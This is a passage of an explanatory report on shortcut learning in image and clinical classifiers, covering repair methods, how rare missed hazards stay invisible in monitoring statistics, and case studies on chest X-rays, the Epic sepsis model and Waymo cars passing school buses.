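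ShortcutProbe does not need group labels. It takes held-out examples that have different labels but receive the same prediction, and searches for features they share inside the network. It then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer lead to correct answers. In Alavi's tests, this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4% on the celebrity photographs, but gave no improvement on two versions of a synthetic dataset of dogs against various backgrounds.

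Both approaches need the classifier to make informative mistakes, so neither would find the vest from the staged pictures.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

A hazard set often has several accidental cues, and developers may know only one of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars image collection to test this situation. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and the classifier must tell urban car types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, so both cues are wrong in only 0.25% of images. That is 10 of the 4,000 images for each label, according to *GRIT* (2025), which uses the same collection.

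The second column below gives accuracy, in percent, on the training mix of groups. The other columns give the change in accuracy, in points, when one or both cues are misleading:

| Training method | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling, background recorded | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
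| Subsampling, object recorded | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, both recorded | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO, both recorded | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Subsampling on one cue removed the loss from that cue but more than tripled the loss from the other. Subsampling on both cues nearly removed both losses, but it lowered performance on the training mix by 26.5 points. It kept only 80 of the 8,000 training images, because it cut each of the eight groups to the size of the smallest, which had 10.

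Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. When Just Train Twice inferred them after one pass through the data, an ordinary classifier's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time, so the method corrected for the background and increased the loss from the object. When it inferred them after two passes, it did the reverse.

Alavi explains this with a linear model, in which the classifier adds up the evidence from the core feature and from each cue, and repairing a cue removes its contribution. Suppose a person on the track contributes 3 points, a vest 4 and daylight 2, and a cue's points are subtracted when it is absent. A victim by day without a vest scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which sets off the alarm. Repairing the daylight cue lowers that score to 3 − 4 = −1, so the classifier misses him. A victim at night without a vest goes from −3 to −1, which is still a miss. In this model,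 repairing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can make the classifier fail on a group it previously got right. AI tools drafted the proofs, and the results agree with Alavi's simulations and largely with the tests on images.

Li and colleagues propose a repair called Last Layer Ensemble, which requires developers to know the types of cue but not to record them for each image. The method swaps backgrounds and objects between images with different labels, trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, and uses another small classifier to weight the layers for each new image.

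Later methods also did well on UrbanCars. In Alavi's tests, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with ordinary training, 80.5% with Group DRO, 86.9% with deep feature reweighting and 88.5% with ShortcutProbe. Training on exact swaps of backgrounds and objects reached 94.1%. Such swaps are possible because researchers assembled the images from separate pieces. The UrbanCars validation data, unlike the railway's, contain misleading cues as often as matching ones, which may have helped ShortcutProbe.

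### Collecting and staging new hazards

The railway could stage the hazard again with the dummy in a dark coat. This would add the missing group directly, and it is probably the best repair for a cue that someone has already noticed. Photographing empty vests on the rails would be even cheaper and would rule out the vest detector. But those pictures would still allow a rule that required both orange and a human shape, which would miss the man in the coat, so only hazards without vests can rule out both rules.

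Simulation offers many more rare events than staging. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses data in which ordinary moments outnumber critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. Their method filters out the obviously safe moments, trains a classifier on the rest, and then fine-tunes it on sequences that ended in a critical event. They report better results than traditional approaches. They mention self-driving cars as a motivation, but they tested the method only on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated walking robot, in each case using the same simulator for training and testing. Testing it for driving would require training on simulated hazards and measuring recall on real ones.

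### How generated hazards acquire their own cue

Suppose an image generator produces 5,000 pictures of people lying on the track, in all kinds of clothing and weather, while the harmless pictures come from the railway's camera. The vest is no longer a reliable cue, but every hazard picture has the generator's slightly smooth textures and no harmless picture does. A classifier that relies only on those textures would be perfect on a test set made the same way and would miss every real victim. The railway could have the generator edit harmless pictures too, such as by adding a bag or a branch to the rails, so that the textures appear under both labels. Some recall tests would still have to use real camera pictures.

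Generated edits can also fail to change the cue. Alavi used an image generator to replace suspected cues and other AI models to check the results. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose to 72.0%, far higher than with ordinary training but 22 points lower than with exact swaps. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check had changed the type of background. On the celebrity photographs, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

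An edit that changes the correct label is more dangerous. If the generator removes the victim along with the vest and the picture keeps the label "hazard", the classifier learns that an empty track is dangerous. In a test on bird photographs with a watermark as a second cue, Alavi corrected for the background but not the watermark. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% with clean edits and 63.4% when 5% of the edits showed the wrong kind of bird.

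Fewer such errors are tolerable when one label is rare. In Alavi's model, the share of bad edits must stay below the share of the rarer label, even when edits cover every cue and the core feature is almost perfectly reliable. In the railway's training set, for example, if 1% of the 20,000 edited harmless pictures accidentally gained a person but kept the label "harmless", there would be 200 mislabeled pictures, as many as the real hazard pictures.

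### Muting a cue with a few labelled images

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of labelled images to locate a cue inside a trained network. One task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Half of the benign images show a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a bandage means a benign lesion.

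Their method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the classifier's internal numbers as a longer list in which few entries are active at once.
2. Using the labelled images, find the entries that correlate most strongly with the presence of a bandage.
3. Set the top 1% of those entries to zero, convert the list back, and pass it to the original final layer.

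The classifier therefore never trains on the labelled images. This table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50, a pretrained network, on malignant lesions with bandages. Without any repair, its accuracy was 33.5%.

| Labelled images per group | Deep feature reweighting | Subsampling by group | Muting, all four groups | Muting, benign images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
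| 50 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| 100 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 74.8 | 74.6 |

With 25 images per group, the two balancing methods reduced performance on the worst-performing group. Muting worked about as well with only benign images, so it didn't need malignant examples to find what in the classifier responded to the bandage. A railway could similarly photograph harmless track with and without an orange vest, then mute whatever in its classifier responds to the vest.

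Muting's advantage depends on the network. With the older AlexNet and 200 images per group, muting reached 58.9% on the lesions, while both balancing methods reached about 66%. On the waterbirds, AlexNet reached 50.3% with muting and 72.1% with subsampling. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that muting works best when specific entries clearly encode the cue. Muting also needs a network that already recognises the core feature.

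### Real examples for training and for checking

Applied to the orange vest, the repairs differ greatly in how many real victims without a vest they need for training:

| Repair | Labels needed | Victims without a vest needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | Hazard or harmless | Some, though nobody has to mark them |
| Subsampling by group | Label and cue for every training picture | Enough for a usable training set when every group is equally small |
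| Group DRO | Label and cue for every training picture | At least one, and enough to prevent memorising |
| Deep feature reweighting | Label and cue for the held-out set | Over 50 before it helped ResNet-50 on the skin lesions |
| Automatic discovery | Usually label and cue for validation | Enough to cause informative mistakes |
| Generated edits | A check that edits preserve the label | None, if the edits work |
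| Muting | The cue in about 50 harmless pictures | None |

Whichever repair the railway chooses, it needs real examples to check the result. If a classifier catches all of n independent victims without a vest, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate solves (1 − miss rate)^n = 0.05. The bound is 26% for 10 victims, about 3% for 100, and about 1% for 300. Ahsan and colleagues' method could do its muting without malignant images, but they still used 200 images per group for validation and another 100 per group for testing. A railway could stage that many checks with a dummy, but it would need many separate occasions, and the results would apply to real victims only as far as they resemble the dummy.

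## How missed hazards stay out of the monitoring statistics

Suppose the railway puts its classifier into service, and a man in a dark coat collapses on the crossing. The classifier raises no alarm, and he gets up and walks away before a train comes. This is an unrecorded miss, a hazard that neither the classifier nor any other source reported. Signallers investigate alarms, but they almost never check the images that raised no alarm, because there are far too many and the classifier is meant to spare people that work. The railway could run the classifier for years without learning that it misses most victims.

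### What reaches the alarm log

Suppose the camera takes 1,000,000 images, 10 of which show a person lying on the track, and the classifier raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. It relies heavily on the orange vest, with a recall of 99% for victims who wear one and 10% for those who don't. Every staged victim wore a vest, so the developers expect a recall of 99%. If only one real victim in ten wears a vest, the true figure is:

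overall recall = (0.1 × 99%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 18.9%

These are the expected numbers for a million images:

| | Every victim wears a vest | One victim in ten wears a vest |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| Hazards missed | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 1,010 | 1,002 |
| Recall | 99% | 19% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.90% |

The total number of alarms falls by only 8. Even if nothing changes, the number of false alarms typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from one batch of a million images to the next, so nobody could notice the drop.

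The number of confirmed hazards falls from about 10 to about 2, a drop too large to be due to chance. If the railway knew that 10 people had lain on the track, this drop would be a clear warning. But the log shows only the number of hazards multiplied by the recall, so 2 confirmed hazards could mean 10 people and a recall of 19%, or 2 people and a recall of 99%. A railway with only the log might conclude that the crossing was safer than it had feared.

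Calculating recall from the log does not help, because the log contains only hazards that set off an alarm, so the result is always 100%. Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains that patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test, so the data do not include the true condition of many patients who test negative.

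Checking a sample of silent cases, where the classifier raised no alarm, can still overstate recall if the calculation doesn't account for how few were checked. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 3,000 patients in which reviewers checked every alarm but only 150 to 400 of the silent cases. Pooling all the checked cases without adjusting for this overstated recall by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Precision was unaffected because it depends only on the alarms, so an operator can know a classifier's precision exactly while having little idea of its recall.

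Unrecorded misses can also get into later training data. If the railway retrains the classifier on images from service and labels every one that raised no alarm "harmless", about eight pictures of victims will enter the training set with the wrong label. Nearly all of them will show victims without vests, which are the examples the classifier most needs to learn from.

### How little a small test can prove

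The railway could rely on its tests instead, but a perfect result proves little if the test contains few hazards. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons the "rule of three". If a series of more than 30 operations had no complications, the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication rate is about 3 divided by the number of operations. A classifier that catches all of 30 independent hazards could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 hazards if the classifier catches them all, or about 470 if it misses one. At 10 hazards per million images, the railway would have to search 30 million images to find 300 real hazards.

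The limit is much weaker for a small group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age bands. If 3 of the 30 test victims wear no vest and the classifier detects all three, its miss rate for victims without vests could still be as high as 63%, according to the exact formula.

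AIhub's *A comprehensive survey on rare event prediction* (2023) found that researchers mostly use standard evaluation methods such as cross-validation, which rotates the examples held out for testing. This rotation puts every hazard in a test set at some point, but a dataset with 30 hazards still provides only 30 to test on.

Clustered test cases prove even less. Suppose the 300 hazards come from 15 staging sessions of 20 pictures each. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a sample is worth with this formula:

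effective number = number of pictures ÷ (1 + (pictures per session − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the results are within a session. At 0.5, the 300 pictures give as much information as 300 ÷ 10.5, or about 29, independent pictures, and the upper limit on the miss rate is back to about 10%. If the classifier always catches either all of a session's pictures or none, the 300 pictures give only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the limit is 18%.

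More sessions would narrow the limit, but only for hazards like the staged ones. With 3,000 independently staged victims in orange vests, the railway could measure 99% recall very precisely while recall on real victims was 19%.

### Why overall figures stay steady

Accuracy barely changes when a classifier fails on a rare group. In the table above it is 99.90% in both columns, because eight extra errors add little to a thousand false alarms. This matters for regulation because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of which were toxic.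 The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

AUC can be just as misleading. At the crossing, only the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless images set off an alarm. The classifier therefore misses a victim who scores higher than 99.5% of harmless images, yet he contributes 0.995 to the average that makes up AUC. If all the missed victims scored like this, AUC would be about 0.996 with a recall of 19%. A group that makes up 2% of the test hazards can lower AUC by at most 0.02, even if every victim in it scores below every harmless image.

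Many operators also use drift detectors, statistical tests that raise an alarm when the data or the classifier's errors change. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four common detectors on artificial loan applications. They trained a classifier to predict which loans would be approved, then gradually changed the approval rule for one subgroup of applicants. When the subgroup was 2% of the applicants, accuracy within it fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about 2%. The detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least about 10% of the data, but none worked satisfactorily on small subgroups. At the crossing, victims appear in 0.001% of the images. At least two of the four detectors track the classifier's errors, which the railway can't do for silent images.

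*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that testing each subgroup separately catches drift in smaller subgroups than testing the data as a whole does. But the railway would have to find the victims without vests before it could test that subgroup for drift.

Other drift tests need no labels. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) used such tests to detect changes in the mix of subgroups among tissue and retinal images, and they suggest using them to monitor deployed systems. At the crossing, such a test might detect the first snow of winter, but eight unusual pictures in a million would hardly change the overall distribution. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depended heavily on sample size.

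*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, points out that a drift test can detect image changes that don't affect the classifier. The classifier's output probabilities can also stay nearly stable under changes that later cause failures in a subgroup, so the absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that recall is still good.

### Classifiers that abstain when unsure

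Developers often let a classifier abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This catches an error only if the classifier's confidence is low, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence. In the earlier example of a classifier with two inputs, the classifier gave the picture of the man in the dark coat a hazard probability of 2.5%, so its confidence that the picture was harmless was 97.5%. If the railway sent the signaller every picture with a hazard probability between 5% and 95%, it would not send this one.

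Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets with known spurious cues. Average accuracy on the cases that the classifier still decided rose on all five as it abstained more. Accuracy on the worst group behaved differently:

- On the celebrity photographs, it fell. The more confident the classifier was about a picture from this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
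- On the waterbirds, a set of chest X-rays and a set of online comments, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier abstained on half of all cases. But accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 points.

The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to detect the tube or another support device instead, and then it fails on patients who have fluid but no device. These patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

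To check that the groups benefited unequally, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave as many right and as many wrong answers in total but abstained equally often on every group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Abstention improved accuracy on every group when the classifier was already about equally accurate across groups, which the researchers achieved with Group DRO. Group DRO needs training examples from every group, so it would not help the railway.

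The accuracy figures exclude cases where the classifier abstains. Abstaining more often can't increase the number of hazards that it wrongly dismisses as harmless, even in a group where accuracy falls. At the crossing, the railway might mistake a low abstention rate on the silent images for evidence that they are harmless.

### Auditing the silent cases

The most direct way to find unrecorded misses is to review a random sample of the silent cases. Tang and colleagues recommend reviewing every alarm as well, then scaling up the misses found in the sample:

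estimated misses = misses in the sample × (silent cases ÷ sample size)

Tang and colleagues tried estimating recall from samples of unflagged charts, using an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence from health records. Reviewers had read all 2,503 patients' charts, so the true recall was known. The algorithm had missed 40 of the 108 recurrences within three years, a recall of 63%. Across repeated samples of 125 unflagged charts, the average estimate was close to the true recall, but the 95% interval ran from about 45% to 87%. Each miss in a sample stood for about 19 in the whole group, so finding one miss instead of two raised the estimated recall from 64% to 78%.

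Misses at the crossing are far rarer, with about 8 among 999,000 silent images. The railway would have to review about 312,000 of these images for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At five seconds per image, the review would take about 430 hours. If the railway reviewed 10,000 and found nothing, the rest could still include about 300 missed hazards. The method also assumes that reviewers can recognise a victim, which may be difficult in a dark or blurred image.

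A second classifier can reduce the work by sorting the silent cases into bins, so that reviewers can sample more from the bins where extra labels are most useful. Weighting the results by the size of each bin keeps the estimate unbiased even if this classifier is poor. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% takes about 96,000 random labels. Sorting reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in their simulations and by 15% to 42% on six Reddit forums. Tang and colleagues sorted patients by the algorithm's own predicted risk and found no consistent gain on the cancer records. At the crossing, sorting by the original classifier's score could steer reviewers towards pictures containing orange and away from the man in the dark coat. Sorting with a general-purpose person detector would probably work better.

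### Other ways to find misses

Checking the classifier against an independent sensor takes much less work. Suppose the railway installs a radar that detects 90% of victims, whatever they wear, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless images. It would detect about nine of the ten victims, and the signaller would have about 1,000 extra images to check instead of 312,000. The classifier would have flagged about 19% of the victims that the radar found. Nine victims are too few for a precise estimate of recall, but enough to rule out a recall of 99%. The estimate assumes that the two devices miss people for unrelated reasons. If a stopped car hides a victim from both, the miss still goes unrecorded. The main drawbacks are the price of the equipment and its false alarms.

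Incident reports cost little to collect, and a single one can prove that the classifier missed a hazard, as documented cases from hospitals and roads show. But reports usually arrive after someone has been hurt. To estimate recall from them, the railway would have to assume that people report every miss and that investigators match each report to the right image. The man who walked away would not appear in any report. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against using spontaneous reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

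The railway could also plant hazards by putting a dummy on the track at times the signaller does not know in advance. It could then calculate recall directly, because it would know the exact number of hazards. It could choose conditions such as dark coats, night-time or snow, and test the whole chain from camera to signaller. The method works only if the dummy looks enough like a real victim. Each test also requires closing the line, and 300 tests would take nearly six years at one a week. Inserting edited pictures into the camera feed would be faster, but the classifier might respond to traces of the editing.

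Finally, the railway can estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between two detectors, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch:

total hazards = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose 1,000 people lie on the track over many years, 100 of them in vests. The classifier finds 189 of them, and a second detector finds 270. If the two work independently, they will both find about 51 of the same people, and the formula gives a total of 189 × 270 ÷ 51, or about 1,000. The calculation uses only alarms that people have checked, so the extra work is running the second detector and checking its alarms.

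The estimate is too low if the detectors share a shortcut. Suppose the second detector finds 90% of victims with vests and 20% of those without. It still finds 270 victims, but the classifier also finds about 107 of them, mostly people in vests. The formula then gives about 477 victims instead of 1,000, and the classifier's recall appears to be 40%, about twice its true value. A second classifier trained on the same staged pictures would probably share the shortcut, so the railway would do better to pair the camera with a detector that cannot sense colour.

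## Missed hazards in hospitals, on roads and on security cameras

In the invented crossing example, investigators could change the victim's coat in the picture the classifier missed, rerun the classifier and compare the scores. After a real failure, outsiders usually learn only that a system did not react to something dangerous. A shortcut is one of five possible causes of such a miss, and ruling out the other four requires access to the classifier. The clearest evidence of shortcuts therefore comes from medical research, though mostly from classifiers that no hospital was using.

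### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can kill a patient if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Patients without a drain need the classifier most, as do those without chest tubes in the X-ray task that Jones and colleagues used.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its overall AUC for collapsed lungs closely matched the published result that its developer had set out to reproduce. But when a radiologist looked through the network's mistakes, he noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then recorded whether a drain was visible for every collapsed lung in the test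 set:

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

The two precision figures exaggerate the difference. The test set has four times as many collapsed lungs with drains as without, so if both figures count the same false alarms, precision would fall from 90% to 69% even if recall were equal. The further drop to 60% would then mean that recall without a drain was about two-thirds of recall with one. The AUC gap is better evidence because AUC does not depend on the size of each group.

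Cases without a drain might also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller collapse or a wrong label. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closer to isolating the drain's effect by examining a known gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect collapsed lungs. Drains were more common in one sex than the other. The gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain. Reliance on drains therefore probably caused much of the gap, although a non-significant difference may still be real.

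Checking for this shortcut takes a lot of work because X-ray collections seldom record whether a drain is present. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second classifier to find the drains in the CheXpert X-rays. This classifier reached an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, so the study kept only the X-rays on which it was most confident. A hospital that wanted to check a commercial product would have to label drains itself.

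Recall can also be low in a subgroup even when no spurious cue is involved. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one uncommon location. Recall was 95.7% in the rarest location, which had about 5% of the fractures, so rarity alone cannot explain the lower recall.

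The same problem affects newer models that take both images and text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good average accuracy can hide very poor accuracy on a single diagnosis. None of these studies tracked a product in use, so we cannot use them to estimate how many patients a hospital's classifier has missed.

### COVID-19 X-rays

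Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and often took them from one source and healthy comparison images from another. A classifier could then use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested the consequences by training classifiers on such data, following published designs. AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but fell to between about 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

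The researchers then looked at which parts of the images influenced the scores. Besides the lungs, these included the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. A second method, which altered X-rays to look more like COVID-19 cases or less like them, identified similar features. Together with the drop in AUC, these findings are strong evidence of a shortcut. The drop alone would be weaker evidence, because COVID-19 might also look different in another hospital's patients.

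DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, if the new hospital also X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a classifier that recognises the machine will still score well there. These were research classifiers too, and the study did not measure missed infections in hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It is not especially rare among hospital patients, but a missed case can be fatal, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

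An outside evaluation published in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis therefore got no timely alert.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Epic's sepsis model identified sepsis before doctors did. It used the records of about 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of whom developed sepsis. AUC was 0.62 for all scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those scores came after clinicians had recognised the illness, and without them AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a figure of 53% when only scores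 from before a blood culture was ordered are counted.

An antibiotic order could be a shortcut, like the orange vest. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well, but an alert at that point adds little to what they know. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes this mismatch between when data reach the model and when a prediction would help. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicions.

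A shortcut is a plausible explanation, though less firmly established than for the X-rays. The first version of the model took antibiotics as an input. But patients also have fewer symptoms before anyone suspects sepsis, so any model would probably do worse at that stage. Withholding the antibiotic orders and scoring the same patients again would be a more direct test. Results also varied at other hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

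Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that recall was 60%:

| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians recognised it | Precision | Sepsis cases excluded |
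|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20.0% |

The old model's AUC in the same systems was 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers exclude scores made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It therefore seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicion, even though its inputs still include medication given, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

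The model still misses many patients. The last column shows patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded the scores from that period, so these patients had no usable score before sepsis began. At Michigan, 60% recall on the remaining 69.9% of sepsis cases means the model flags only about 42% of all cases in advance. The threshold for 60% recall also varied across hospitals, from 14 to 37 points out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

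This evaluation left out some missed cases because it counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient with sepsis was therefore counted as a true negative if the model raised no alert and the staff did not suspect an infection.

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Outside evaluations made the weaknesses of the first version public, but by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used it. The second version was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals.

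### Driverless cars and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car run by the taxi company Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report as the reason and lists only this one incident. The investigators thought it very likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

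Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a software release in August changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses, and after the release, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. If this account is correct, the fault came after perception, and retraining the classifier on more pictures of buses would not have fixed it.

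Waymo found the problem through its own field monitoring and traced the first known event to 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on all affected cars. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count, using cameras it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024, originally to catch human drivers. By 24 November it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo. The difference between 12 and 19 could arise, for example, because some passes had not led to a citation by then, or because some had a cause other than the one Waymo described.

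### School buses after the recall

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying it believed the fix had improved safety enough.

The passes continued after Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the update. The district counted five more in a memo of 20 November, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later passes are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and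 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. When the total was 22, children were visible in seven of the videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

The pass on 12 January has the best public documentation and had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear daylight, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the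 bus.

That pass is not evidence of a perception shortcut, because the software had treated the scene as a possible hazard and referred it to a person, who answered wrongly. The referral suggests that the software was uncertain about the signals, but glare, an unfamiliar bus or many other things can make a classifier uncertain. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause of this and similar incidents.

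On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

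A majority of incidents after the fix does not imply that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted almost a year. Still, even one later incident with the same cause would mean that the fix was incomplete. NHTSA has not yet determined the cause, and the query is partly meant to identify what led to the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

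A perception problem remains possible. In January, Waymo said that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which would be consistent with the cars sometimes misreading the signals. Waymo could check by altering one cue at a time in its recordings, but an outsider watching a video of a car passing a bus cannot tell whether the classifier failed to detect the stop arm or the planner failed to respond to it.

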